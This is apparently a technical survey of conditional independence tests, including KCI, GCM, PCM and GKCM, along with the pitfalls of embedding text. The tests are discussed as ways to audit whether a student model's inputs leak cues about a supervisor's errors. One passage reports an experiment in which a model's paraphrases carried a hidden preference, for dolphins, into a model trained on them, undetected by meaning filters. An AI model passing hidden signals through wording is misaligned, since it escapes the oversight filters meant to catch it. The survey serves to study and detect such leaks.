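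KCI can detect this dependence if its lengthscale suits the sine wave. He and colleagues derive a formula for the statistic's true value when the embeddings are exact. For β = 3, this value is largest at a lengthscale of about 0.34, close to 1/β. At a lengthscale of 1 it is a fifth as large, and at 10 it is about 6,000 times smaller. With a long lengthscale, regions with opposite correlations count as similar, so the correlations cancel. A very short lengthscale leaves too few similar pairs.

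Earlier versions of the test reused the kernel that best predicted S or X from Z. But the cosine and the exponential change more slowly than the correlation, so a good kernel for the regressions can be a poor one for the test. He et al. instead choose the lengthscale that maximises the estimated signal-to-noise ratio, which is KCI divided by its standard deviation. In large samples this approximately maximises power. They choose the lengthscale on the training sample and run the test on separate data.

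This greatly reduced misses in the simulation. But the ratio is also high wherever the regression errors agree. With 200 training examples, the false-alarm rate rose sharply over a range of lengthscales, and the selection tended to choose from that range. With 1,000 training examples, the rate stayed close to 5% at every lengthscale. In a test of ordinary independence, shuffling would keep the false-alarm rate exact whichever kernel the developer chose, but no such shuffle exists here.

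He and colleagues also ran a version in which Z has three coordinates. In one scenario, S, X and their correlation all depend on the same coordinate. In the other, each of the three depends on a different coordinate. They used 200 training examples, 200 test examples and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared coordinate | 21% | 0% |
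| Separate coordinates | 10% | 8% |

With 100 runs, the false-alarm rates have standard errors of about four and three percentage points. The first rate is clearly above 5%, the second probably is, and the gap between them is about twice its standard error. The gap plausibly arises because errors that depend on the same coordinate are more strongly related than errors that depend on unrelated ones. This effect probably also helps explain why the test had no misses with a shared coordinate, since regression errors can also push the statistic over the threshold when the dependence is real.

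The shared coordinate is the more realistic scenario for an auditor, because an argument's validity, difficulty and topic can each affect both the prose and the student's input.

### Using one regression, or splitting the sample

KCI regresses both S and X on Z, but in principle regressing one of them is enough. The residual f(S) − E[f(S) | Z] averages zero at every value of Z, so its product with any function of Z also averages zero. E[g(X) | Z] is a function of Z, so subtracting it from g(X) doesn't change the average in Daudin's condition. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) uses this result in a measure called CIRCE, which regresses only S on Z.

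CIRCE was a tool for training. A developer fits the regression for S once, in advance, and then penalises a network whenever its output is still related to the residuals, so no new regression is needed each time the network changes. As a test, however, CIRCE generally does much worse than KCI, according to He and colleagues. CIRCE's bias formula has the whole conditional mean of X in place of the error Δ_X, and that mean is usually much larger. In the example of the reader's notes, an error in predicting polish would be multiplied by the full chance that the notes mention a mistake.

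Pogodin and colleagues therefore keep a regression for X, but only to reduce bias. Their version, SplitKCI, fits this regression separately on two halves of the training sample. When comparing examples i and j, it takes the residual of X for i from one half and for j from the other, so errors specific to one half no longer reinforce themselves. The regression for X can be rough without invalidating the measure, so the developer can concentrate on the regression for S, which needs only pairs of S and Z. These may be easy to collect. For example, if Z is a text, the developer can use any text whose original prose is on record.

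SplitKCI's inventors derive an upper bound on the bias under the null hypothesis that has much smaller constants for SplitKCI than for KCI, though they doubt that KCI's large constants are realistic. As the training sample grows, both bounds shrink at the same rate. Splitting also cannot remove an error that both halves share, such as a failure to extract validity from the text. He et al., who include several of SplitKCI's inventors, consider splitting helpful but far from a solution.

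### Bounds from learning theory

Another approach is to allow for the regression error explicitly. If the cue is yes or no, S and X are independent given Z exactly when X has the same distribution given Z for polished and unpolished prose. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, compare two such conditional distributions. They fit a kernel ridge regression to each group and compute a bound B(z) on its error that holds at every z at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The test rejects at z if

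‖μ̂₁(z) − μ̂₀(z)‖ > B₁(z) + B₀(z).

If the true means at z are equal and both bounds hold, the two estimates cannot be far enough apart to raise an alarm. The probability of a false alarm anywhere is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₀, at any sample size. The test also shows at which values of Z the groups differ, so an auditor could find which arguments reveal their prose.

The guarantee assumes that the conditional means belong to the kernel's function space and that the developer knows upper limits on their size in that space and on the noise. With a Gaussian kernel, the first assumption rules out a mean that jumps with the thirtieth decimal digit of Z. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are unavailable in practice and that the resulting bounds tend to be overcautious, so they replace the bounds with a heuristic bootstrap that lacks the guarantee. In simulations with 100 examples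 per group, the bootstrap kept false alarms within the permitted rate, but they drew the true functions from the kernel's function space, which ensured that the first assumption held.

### Testing by betting

An auditor who receives trusted labels in small batches may want to test after every batch and stop once the evidence is strong. But each time an ordinary test is repeated at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false alarm increases. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) proposes SKCI, a sequential version of KCI meant to avoid this increase.

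The test is a series of bets against independence. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of current wealth on each batch, which multiplies it by 1 + λV, where V is the payoff. If the expected payoff under the null hypothesis is never above zero and wealth cannot become negative, the probability that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Rejecting independence when wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the auditor checks the results.

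The payoff compares the new batch with past data using KCI's products of residuals, then divides the result by the same measure computed within the past data. It is close to 1 if the dependence in the past data continues, however weak it is. Under the null hypothesis, it averages zero if the embeddings are exact. With payoffs of 1 and a stake of one half, wealth passes 20 after eight batches, or 160 examples in batches of 20. Each batch is used first for testing, then for calibrating the next bet, and finally for training the regressions.

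Occasional payoffs below −1 could make wealth negative, so SKCI raises them to −1. This favours the bettor, and SKCI subtracts a small amount from every payoff to compensate. It calculates this amount from a normal approximation that treats the embeddings as exact, so the 5% guarantee is only approximate. He and Sutherland prove that the false-alarm rate over T batches is at most

α · exp(λ₁U₁ + … + λ_T U_T),

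where U_t bounds the average payoff under the null hypothesis for batch t. U_t includes the product of the two regression errors, so a small error in either one helps. But it also includes a term proportional to 1/(bε²), where b is the batch size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the experiments' values of b = 20 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this factor is 50 billion. Unless the kernel values are tiny, the bound guarantees nothing at those settings, and the case for SKCI rests on its performance in experiments.

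They compared SKCI with three other sequential tests, mostly over 100 runs. All four controlled false alarms when given the distribution of S given Z, but the other three often failed to do so when they had to estimate it from the incoming data. One task tested whether a full image gives any information about an object's shape beyond what part of the image gives. When the part contained the whole object, the full image added no information, yet the other tests soon rejected independence almost every time. SKCI gave far fewer false alarms, and all four tests detected the dependence when the part cut off some of the object. SKCI also did well on simulated recordings of 200 neurons and on the three-coordinate problem above, where the others missed the dependence, gave many false alarms or both.

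One experiment used car insurance data from four US states to test whether premiums depend on the share of minority residents in a neighbourhood, given the drivers' risk. SKCI rarely gave false alarms, while two of the other tests gave them nearly every time. But each state's result was a majority vote across insurance companies, which hides false alarms that affect only a few companies, so SKCI's error rate for a single company may be higher.

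### How an auditor should read the result

An auditor who holds only the true label fixed does not need kernel regression, because shuffling within classes gives an exact guarantee on the false-alarm rate. Kernel tests are meant for cases where Z is richer, such as a difficulty score or an embedding of the text.

If a kernel test rejects, either the student's input reveals the cues beyond what Z explains, or the regressions failed to capture something in Z that affects both. The auditor can keep the test examples fixed and improve the regressions with more training data or a better model, which should make a false alarm fade but not real dependence. A rejection that appears only after the auditor adds test examples is ambiguous, since either cause would produce it.

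The auditor can also estimate the false-alarm rate on artificial data. In the insurance study, He and Sutherland grouped drivers with similar risk and shuffled the premiums within each group, which made the null hypothesis approximately true. If the test rejects 20% of such data sets at a nominal 5% level, a rejection on the real data is weak evidence against the null hypothesis. Even if the rate is near 5%, false alarms may be more common on real data, because shuffling also removes any influence that Z has within the groups. Regressions are most likely to miss such fine-grained influences.

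The test may fail to reject despite a real leak because the sample is too small or the lengthscale is unsuitable. Regression errors usually cause false alarms, but they can also hide a leak. In the example of the reader's notes, these errors gave the residuals a covariance of −0.045. If the notes also revealed the polish in a way that added +0.045 at every text, the two covariances would cancel and the test would not detect the leak.

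## Regression tests based on the covariance of residuals

Kernel tests give false alarms mainly when their regressions fail, and those regressions have to estimate the whole distributions of X and S given Z. Shah and Peters proposed a simpler test, the generalised covariance measure (GCM), whose regressions only have to estimate two averages. They argue that because no useful test is valid for every null distribution, users need tests whose suitability they can judge. The validity of most tests depends on properties of the entire joint distribution, which are hard to guess, whereas GCM's depends almost entirely on how well two regressions predict, and statisticians have long experience with prediction.

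### The test step by step

For now, let X and S each be a single number, as in the example of the reader's notes, where X records a mistake, S records polish, and Z is the text.

1. Regress X on Z with any method and take the residuals.
2. Do the same for S.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each example. Call the product Rᵢ.
4. Divide the mean product by its standard error, which gives T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).
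5. At the 5% level, reject independence if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96, as for a standard normal variable.

Suppose the mean product over 900 arguments is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard error is 0.24/30 = 0.008, so T is 2.5, the p-value is about 0.012, and the test rejects independence.

The regressions can use the same examples as the test. Shah and Peters usually recommend this over splitting the sample, because regressions tend to make larger errors on examples they were not fitted to. The relevant error is the distance between the prediction and the true average of X given Z, not between the prediction and X. A model that fits every X exactly has residuals of zero, but its predictions include the noise in X, so they are far from the true average.

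### Why slow regressions are enough

Let ε and ξ be the residuals of X and S that perfect regressions would leave, and let Δ_X and Δ_S be the errors of the actual regressions at a given Z. The product of the actual residuals is then

(ε + Δ_X)(ξ + Δ_S) = εξ + εΔ_S + ξΔ_X + Δ_XΔ_S.

If X and S are independent given Z, the first term averages zero, and the central limit theorem gives its sum a normal distribution. The second and third terms multiply noise in one variable by the regression error for the other. They also average out, and they become negligible as the regressions improve. Only the last term can shift T systematically. After the scaling by √n, its contribution to the numerator is √n times the average of Δ_XΔ_S, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most

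√(n · A_X · A_S),

where A_X and A_S are the mean squared errors of the two regressions. This vanishes if the product A_X · A_S shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough, for example, that each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, and a very accurate regression for one variable can make up for a poor one for the other.

A regression with a fixed number of coefficients can reach a mean squared error of order 1/n, so 1/√n is a modest requirement. If Z is a single number and the average of X changes by at most a constant times the change in Z, standard methods reach n^(−2/3). The following table shows the approximate false-alarm rate at the 5% level, assuming that the noise product εξ has a standard deviation of 1, in the worst case, where the two regressions make identical errors on every example.

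| Examples | Mean squared errors fixed at 0.01 | Mean squared errors of n^(−2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 5.5% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 5.1% |

Even a small error eventually ruins the test if it does not shrink as the sample grows, but a larger error becomes harmless if it shrinks at an ordinary rate. If the developer had regressed only S on Z, as in CIRCE, the shift could be as large as √(n · A_S) for an X of typical size 1. When A_S is n^(−2/3), this bound grows with the sample and reaches 10 at a million examples.

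Kernel tests need a similar product of errors to be small, but for a whole set of features instead of two averages. Shah and Peters also prove that the GCM guarantee holds uniformly over a class of null distributions if, across the whole class, the product of errors shrinks fast enough, each regression's error vanishes, and the noise is neither degenerate nor too heavy-tailed. A single sample size then brings the false-alarm rate close to 5% for every distribution in the class. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the class excludes the distributions that the regressions cannot learn.

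The class can be small when Z has many coordinates. If we know only that the two averages are smooth, at least one of them needs a smoothness of half the number of coordinates, or roughly five derivatives for ten coordinates. This is too much to assume for an embedding with hundreds of coordinates. If both averages are linear and involve only a few of the coordinates, however, the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, is accurate enough. As *Algorithm-agnostic significance testing in supervised learning with multimodal data* (2024) points out, the procedure requires only that some regression method can predict well from Z, so Z can also be an image or a text.

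### Why not test whether the residuals are independent?

GCM looks only at the covariance of the residuals. It may seem better to test whether the residuals are fully independent, since this would detect more kinds of dependence. But residuals can be dependent even when X and S are independent given Z. In Shah and Peters's example,

X = Z · N₁ and S = Z · N₂,

where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. Once Z is known, only the unrelated N₁ and N₂ remain, so the null hypothesis is true. The average of X given Z is zero at every Z, and so is that of S, so perfect regressions leave X and S unchanged as residuals. Both residuals tend to be large when Z is far from zero. Their squares have a correlation of 0.25, which a good independence test will detect and report as a false alarm. The same could happen with arguments if long texts vary more than short ones both in how many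 mistakes the notes mention and in how many hedges the original prose contained.

GCM remains valid here because the covariance of these residuals is zero and because the test divides by the standard deviation of their products, which is √3. The usual test for partial correlation instead divides by the product of the residuals' separate standard deviations, which is 1. It therefore underestimates the variability of its statistic, and in large samples it gives false alarms about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

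### The first simulations

Shah and Peters first illustrated their own impossibility theorem. They drew Z from a standard normal distribution and set

X = f(Z) + noise and S = f(Z) + separate noise, with f(z) = exp(−z²/2) · sin(az).

The function f is a wave that fades out away from zero and oscillates faster as a increases. X and S are independent given Z for every a. With boosted regression trees as the regression method, GCM gave too many false alarms at a = 6 with 100 examples, at a = 12 with 1,000 and at a = 18 with 10,000. With more examples, the trees could learn waves that oscillate faster, but there was always a faster one that they could not learn. A regression that misses the wave entirely leaves residuals with a covariance of about 0.29, which is enough to cause a false alarm more than half the time with 100 examples.

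Shah and Peters prove uniform validity for kernel ridge regression if the two averages have a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, and the example violates this assumption. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared norm of f is about 10¹⁶ for a = 6 and 10¹⁴¹ for a = 18, so no bound covers every a. But a function with a large norm isn't always hard to learn, since a slightly modified constant function can have one too.

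They then compared GCM with three other tests: the kernel test KCI; the residual prediction test, which checks whether the residuals still contain predictable structure; and a test for full independence of the residuals. They used samples of 50 to 400 examples from five designs: the wave with a = 2, the wave with a = 4, a Z with two coordinates, an X and S with two coordinates each, and multiplicative noise. GCM kept false alarms near 5% once the sample was large enough to estimate the averages, while the test for independent residuals did not. When they added 0.2X to S, every method except the residual prediction test detected the dependence more often as the sample grew.

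These early results are promising but limited. The experiments used only 100 data sets per setting, so according to the paper, an observed false-alarm rate of up to 11% is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The added dependence was also linear, the kind GCM detects best.

### Dependence that GCM misses

GCM averages the covariance of X and S given Z over all values of Z, so relationships with opposite signs can cancel. For example, notes that mention a mistake might tend to accompany polished prose in law arguments and clumsy prose in plumbing arguments. If the two relationships are equally strong and equally common, GCM misses both, but the student can still learn them because the topic is in its input.

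In a numerical example from *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann, 2021), Z is standard normal, X is Z plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and S is Z plus separate noise of the same size plus 0.15X². The covariance of X and S given Z is 0.027Z, which is positive for half of the examples, negative for the other half and zero on average. With 200 examples, GCM rejected independence about as rarely as it would have if X and S were independent given Z. With the linear term 0.3X in place of 0.15X², GCM was the most powerful of the tests compared.

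A weighted version of the test multiplies each product of residuals by a weight w(Z). Ideally the weight is +1 where the covariance is positive and −1 where it is negative, so that the covariances add up instead of cancelling. If X and S are independent given Z, the products average zero at every Z, so the weighted products also average zero for any choice of weight. One way to estimate the weight is to regress the products on Z using part of the data (30% in the experiments) and take the sign of the prediction. T is then computed on the rest of the data. This split is essential because weights chosen on the test data could make every product positive.

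The other version uses a fixed list of weights. The list has seven weights for each coordinate of Z, each switching from −1 to +1 at a different cut-off point, plus a constant weight that recovers plain GCM. The test takes the largest T in absolute value and adjusts the threshold for the number of weights tried. There are 8 weights when Z is a single number and 71 when it has ten coordinates, but an embedding with 768 coordinates would need 5,377.

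Both versions lose some power where GCM already works well. In simulations, Scheidegger and colleagues found many cases where GCM was somewhat better. They also found cases where a weighted version had very high power and GCM had very low power, but none where the opposite was true. In data on Boston house prices, GCM found five of thirteen variables relevant and the weighted versions found three. In simulated data on the power output of wave farms, the 32 variables were the coordinates of 16 energy converters, so by symmetry either all or none should matter. GCM found none relevant, the version with estimated weights found 11, and the version with fixed weights found all 32.

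If X and S are both yes-no variables, any dependence between them given Z produces a nonzero covariance at some value of Z, so the version with estimated weights eventually detects it if the regressions are good enough. With other variables, the test can miss dependence. For example, if X is standard normal and S = X² plus noise, both independent of Z, the covariance is zero at every Z, so no choice of weights helps.

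### Learning what to look for

*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this last example to motivate the projected covariance measure (PCM), which tests whether X helps to predict the average of S once Z is known. For a yes-no cue, the average determines the whole distribution, so this is the same as testing conditional independence. Because X can be as complicated as a whole text, PCM suits a developer who wants to know whether the student's input, and not just one feature of it, reveals whether the original prose was polished.

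The test splits the data into two halves. On the first half, the developer trains a model to predict S from X and Z together, then subtracts the part of this prediction that Z alone explains. The remainder is a single number for each example that estimates how much X changes the prediction of S. The developer divides it by an estimate of the variance of S given X and Z, which gives more weight to examples where S is less noisy. On the second half, the developer runs GCM with this number in place of X. The first half determines the expected sign of T, so the test rejects at the 5% level only if T is above 1.64.

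PCM usually avoids dividing zero by zero when independence holds, even though the true remainder is then zero. A linear model shows why. The estimated remainder is a small coefficient β̂ times X, plus a function of Z that the second regression removes. Every product of residuals contains the factor β̂, and their standard deviation contains its size, so the size cancels in T and only the sign is left. The sign comes from separate data, so it does not disturb the normal distribution of T. Lundborg and colleagues extend the argument to other regression methods, under conditions that again require a product of two prediction errors to be small.

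A more obvious approach is to train one model with X and one without, and compare their errors on separate parts of the data, but this is much less sensitive. Let τ be the true reduction in mean squared error from adding X. Each model's error is uncertain by about 1/√n, so the comparison misses any τ much smaller than this. In a linear model, PCM can detect a τ of order 1/n. For 10,000 examples, that is roughly 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for the two-model approach.

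A different random split of the data can change whether the test rejects, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits and keeping the threshold of 1.64. They used six splits in their experiments. The average varies less than a single T, so this version tends to give false alarms less than 5% of the time.

They also compared the tests on dependence that GCM cannot detect. PCM had good power both when the covariance changed sign with Z and when it was zero at every Z. The weighted test with estimated weights had appreciable power in the first case but little in the second. PCM can still miss dependence if the first model fails to learn it, or if X affects the spread of S but not its average, which cannot happen with a yes-no cue.

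### Adding kernels back

Another way to detect more is to apply GCM to many functions of X and S at once, using kernels. *A general framework for the analysis of kernel-based tests* (2022) put GCM and its weighted version into kernel form. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, propose a test (GKCM) that replaces X and S with their kernel feature vectors and allows any regression method that can predict such vectors. With rᵢ and qᵢ as the residual feature vectors of S and X, the statistic is

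T = (1/n) · Σ ⟨rᵢ, rⱼ⟩ · ⟨qᵢ, qⱼ⟩, summed over all i and j.

The GKCM statistic is close to the KCI statistic from the previous section with the kernel on Z removed. Bergen and colleagues left that kernel out because it can amplify regression errors and so cause false alarms. GKCM can detect that S is related to X², but without the kernel on Z it misses dependence that cancels over Z for every pair of functions.

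They prove uniform validity under conditions like those of GCM, including the product of errors below 1/n, but leave open which families of distributions satisfy the conditions. Their main practical change is to use random forests instead of kernel ridge regression. Ridge regression needs a lengthscale for each coordinate of Z, and trying many combinations is slow, while forests often do well without tuning. Each tree repeatedly splits the examples by their values of Z so that the feature vectors within a group become more alike, and the forest predicts a weighted average of the training examples that share a group with the new one.

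| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GCM | Covariance that is nonzero on average over Z | Covariance that cancels over Z, and dependence without covariance |
| Weighted GCM (estimated weights) | Covariance that is nonzero at some values of Z | Dependence without covariance at any Z |
| PCM | Any effect of X on the average of S | Effects on only the spread or shape of S |
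| GKCM | Average covariance between functions of X and S | Dependence that cancels over Z for every pair of functions |

### Inputs with many coordinates

If the student's input is an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, the developer can run GCM on each coordinate and take the largest absolute value of T. If there are several cues, the developer takes the maximum over every pair of a coordinate and a cue. To find the threshold, the developer estimates how the products of residuals are correlated across pairs, simulates normal variables with the same correlations many times, and records the largest absolute value each time. Shah and Peters prove that this works even with more pairs than examples, provided that the noise is well behaved and the regression errors are smaller than before by factors that grow only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

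Each regression leaves some bias. Summing the squares of all the T values would accumulate the biases of hundreds of regressions, while the bias of the maximum is no larger than the worst single one. The maximum is also better at detecting a cue that shows up in only a few coordinates.

Testing many coordinates raises the threshold for each one. With one cue and 768 unrelated coordinates, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 4.0, and detecting a given covariance in one coordinate with 80% probability takes about three times as many examples. The threshold is lower if the coordinates are correlated. The developer also needs 769 regressions, and a bad regression for one coordinate can cause a false alarm if the regression for the cue makes a similar error. PCM avoids most of this work by condensing the input into one number, but it must learn that number from half of the data.

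GCM can detect other kinds of dependence with the same maximum if the developer adds extra coordinates, such as squares of X or products of X and Z. The choice of coordinates can't depend on the data. Each one raises the threshold slightly and requires another regression, and some transformations have averages that are hard to learn.

### How the tests compare

Later simulations confirm that the false-alarm rate depends on the regression. Scheidegger and colleagues tested GCM and its weighted versions on null distributions with 100 to 400 examples. With 400 examples, all the tests had false-alarm rates close to 5% when Z was a single number or had ten coordinates with additive effects. When the effects were not additive, tests using regressions that assumed additivity produced too many false alarms.

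Bergen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with seven coordinates in Z and 500 to 2,000 examples. In three of four null designs, GKCM with random forests had a false alarm rate close to 5% at every sample size. Every other test had a clearly higher rate in several designs or sample sizes. GKCM also had at least as much power as any other test against two nonlinear kinds of dependence, but below-average power against a weak linear one. Tuning one setting of the ridge regressions removed most of the kernel tests' excess false alarms but also some of their power, so part of the earlier power had evidently come from regression errors.

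Each of these comparisons comes from the inventors of one of the tests, and their own test generally did well. PCM's results show how much this can matter. Both Lundborg and colleagues and Bergen and colleagues used a null design in which X and S follow the same fast sine wave in one coordinate of Z, and the other six coordinates are irrelevant. Lundborg and colleagues used regressions that add up a smooth curve for each coordinate, and PCM's false-alarm rate was close to 5% in the larger samples. Bergen and colleagues used random forests that a standard package tuned automatically, and the rate was above 50%. When they set the forests' settings by hand, the rate fell to about 5% at every sample size, and PCM did better in this design than all the other tests, including their own.

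### Is a regression easier to judge than a test?

The PCM results count against Shah and Peters's claim that a good regression is easier to choose than a valid test. A careful user would probably choose automatic tuning, and nothing about the test showed that the false-alarm rate had increased tenfold. Shah and Peters acknowledge that choosing a good regression is mathematically as impossible as choosing a valid test, but they argue that knowledge of the subject helps more with regressions.

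Two regressions are easier to compare than two tests. A developer can measure how well each regression predicts new examples and keep the better one, but cannot tell from real data which of two tests is giving the false alarm. However, the error on new examples combines the regression's own error with noise that no regression can remove, and only the first part matters for the test.

In the example of the reader's notes, a regression that learns nothing about validity predicts a 45% chance of polish for every text, and its mean squared error on new texts is 0.2475. One that detects validity perfectly has an error of 0.225. For predicting a mistake in the notes, the corresponding errors are 0.25 and 0.16. A developer who sees 0.2475 and 0.25 cannot tell whether the texts contain nothing more to learn, in which case the test is valid, or whether the regressions have failed to detect validity.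 In the second case, the regressions' own errors are 0.0225 and 0.09, and the product of these is about 0.002, already twice 1/n at 1,000 examples.

Prediction error can also make a regression look worse than it is for this purpose. The shift in T depends on the average of Δ_XΔ_S, so two poor regressions do harm only if what they miss is related, as when both miss the same feature of Z. The prediction error of each regression on its own does not show whether this has happened.

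Knowledge of the subject can help here, as Shah and Peters hoped. A developer who suspects that the regressions don't account for validity can add the trusted labels as an input. This makes both regressions more accurate, and it doesn't change the null hypothesis, because the text already determines validity. The developer can do the same with difficulty or topic, but not with a shared feature that nobody has thought of.

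## Conditional independence tests on text

The tests in the last two sections work on numbers, but supervisors and students mostly read text, so a developer first has to turn the text into embeddings. An embedding loses some of the text's information, and the consequences depend on whether the developer embeds the student's input, the cues or the text held fixed.

### Embedding the student's input or the cues

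If X and S are independent given Z, so are any features computed from them, so embedding X or S cannot make a true null hypothesis false. But the embedding model must not have learned from the test examples' cues. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) covers embeddings that avoid this problem, such as those trained on outside data or without labels.

But the embedding may discard the leak, and the test will then miss it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested thirteen embedding models on a retrieval task that depended on numbers in the text. Their average accuracy was 54%, and guessing would have given about 50%. If the stripped arguments still included the original submission's word count, which reveals how wordy the prose was, an embedding might lose that number.

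A leak can also lie entirely in the wording. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told the language model GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The effect was 11 points for eagles and small or uncertain for three other animals. They tested filters rather than embeddings, but an embedding model that gives similar vectors to texts with the same meaning could easily discard such differences in wording.

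For a certificate, this loss of power is worse than false alarms. A false alarm may lead the developer to reject a usable training set-up, but a missed leak can lead to a certificate for a student that will copy the supervisor's mistakes. The student reads the text, not the embedding, so an upper bound on what the embedding reveals about S does not limit what X reveals.

### Embedding the text held fixed

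A developer who holds only the true label fixed can test within each class and doesn't need to embed Z. When Z is a text, embedding it can cause false alarms. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, give the example of replies to an online post, where the opinion in the post affects both how polite the replies are and how many votes they get. Suppose politeness and votes are independent given the post, but the embedding represents only the post's topic and not its opinion. Politeness and votes are then still related given the embedding, and any test that can detect this relationship will reject independence with enough data.

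The same can happen in the reader's notes example, where validity is the only link between the notes (X) and the polish of the original prose (S). The earlier false alarms arose because the regressions failed to extract validity from the text of the argument (Z). If the embedding does not contain validity, no regression on it can extract validity, however many examples the developer collects. The residuals of X and S then have a correlation of −0.18, and with 1,000 examples GCM gives a false alarm almost every time.

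Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, work out when the embedding of Z is good enough. They call it sufficient if it retains all the information in Z about either S or the embedded X. If it retains all the information about S, for example, then whatever it discards is unrelated to S and cannot create a link between S and X. For PCM, it is enough that the embedding predicts the average of S as well as the full text does.

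The second option is easier to satisfy if the embedding of X is coarse, because Z's embedding then has less information to retain. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms by using a coarser summary of the student's input, but this makes the test more likely to miss a leak.

No test can confirm sufficiency in general. An embedding retains everything in the text about S only if the text and S are independent given the embedding. This is another conditional independence hypothesis, so the impossibility theorem applies to it too. Simnacher and colleagues consider exact sufficiency implausible for any learned embedding. In practice, the error caused by insufficiency must be small compared with 1/√n, so an embedding that is good enough for 1,000 examples may not be good enough for 50,000.

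### The size of the bias

Thams and Lundborg calculate how much correlation an insufficient embedding creates. As in the analysis of GCM, each residual is the sum of noise and an error. Here the error is the part that the full text would have predicted but the embedding does not. If X and S are independent given the text, only these missed parts contribute to the covariance, and the correlation of the residuals is, in absolute value,

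|λ| · √(R²_X · R²_S),

where λ is the correlation between the missed parts. R²_X is the share of X's residual variance, after regression on the embedding, that the full text would explain, and R²_S is the same for S.

In the notes example, the mean squared errors given earlier (0.2475 and 0.225 for polish, 0.25 and 0.16 for the notes) make R²_S 9% and R²_X 36%. Both missed parts depend only on validity, so λ is −1. The formula gives √(0.09 × 0.36) = 0.18, as before.

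The bias is zero if the embedding misses nothing about one of the two variables, or if what it misses about one is unrelated to what it misses about the other. For example, an embedding could lose an argument's validity, which affects the notes, and a regional term, which affects the polish, without causing bias if the two are uncorrelated. This applies to GCM and similar tests, which measure only the covariance of the residuals. A test for every kind of dependence requires the embedding to capture more. It could give a false alarm, for example, if the embedding omitted the text's length and both X and S varied more for long texts.

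A developer can allow for the bias by assuming an upper limit on √(R²_X · R²_S). Thams and Lundborg call this limit a tolerance. Their robust test rejects independence only if the observed correlation exceeds the tolerance by more than chance would explain. The test allows for the worst case, in which λ is 1 or −1, so the developer doesn't need to know λ.

Suppose the developer assumes that the best predictions of X and S from the embedding have mean squared errors at most 10% larger than those of the best predictions from the text. The tolerance is then 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.091. If the observed correlation is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02, it is six standard errors from zero, and the ordinary test rejects with a p-value below 10⁻⁸. But the correlation is only about 1.45 standard errors above the tolerance, so the robust test has a p-value of about 0.07 and does not reject at the 5% level.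 It would reject only if the tolerance were below 0.087.

The assumption determines the result here, and data can show that a tolerance is too small but not that it is large enough. If adding a second embedding improves the predictions of both X and S, the first one must have missed at least that much, but Thams and Lundborg found that this check often fails to detect what is missing. They took 15,521 newsgroup posts and calculated artificial values of X and S from two embeddings of each post, so that the smaller embedding had a true √(R²_X · R²_S) of 0.109. Adding the larger embedding, which contained everything the smaller one missed, produced no measurable improvement in a typical run, even with 10,000 posts, because its 768 extra coordinates added too much estimation error to the regression.

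The newsgroup experiment also shows that a sufficient embedding does not guarantee a valid test. The two embeddings together were sufficient, and the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% with ordinary least squares, but it was 73% at 10,000 posts with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients to improve predictions. Least squares can also give too many false alarms when there are few examples per coordinate. With the smaller, 384-coordinate embedding and uncorrelated missed parts, the formula gives no bias, but the false-alarm rate was 51% with 500 posts. The rate fell to between 7% and 10% with 2,000 or more posts.

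### Independence that holds exactly

In the newsgroup experiment, X and S were artificial numbers. Thams and Lundborg next used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to generate text for which conditional independence is certain. For each of 3,000 posts, the model wrote a reader's comment and, in a separate call, a newsletter summary. A randomly assigned persona, such as a critical or an enthusiastic reader, added noise to the comment. X and S were sentiment scores calculated from the comment and the summary. The two calls shared only the post and the fixed model, so the scores are independent given the post.

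Without adjustment for the post, the comment and summary scores had a correlation of 0.516, because a cheerful post leads to both a cheerful comment and a cheerful summary. Adjusting for an embedding of the post should have removed this correlation, but 0.215 remained with one standard embedding model and 0.232 with another. The ordinary test gave false alarms with every embedding.

Thams and Lundborg also made embeddings from the generating model's own internal states, averaging the states of its last layer over the words of the prompt and keeping between 64 and 768 coordinates. The remaining correlation was about as large as before. The model must have had the relevant information while it wrote, but averaging may have lost some of it, or the regressions may have been unable to extract it from 3,000 examples. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

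To measure the bias directly, they had the model write 20 more comments and 20 more summaries for each post. Two comments on the same post share only what the post determines, so their covariance equals the variance in X that the full post would explain. The covariance between a comment and a separately written summary likewise measures how much the post moves both scores together. Subtracting what the embedding predicts leaves the parts it misses. The correlation λ between those parts was between 0.64 and 0.72, and the formula predicted the remaining correlation to within 0.006 for every embedding.

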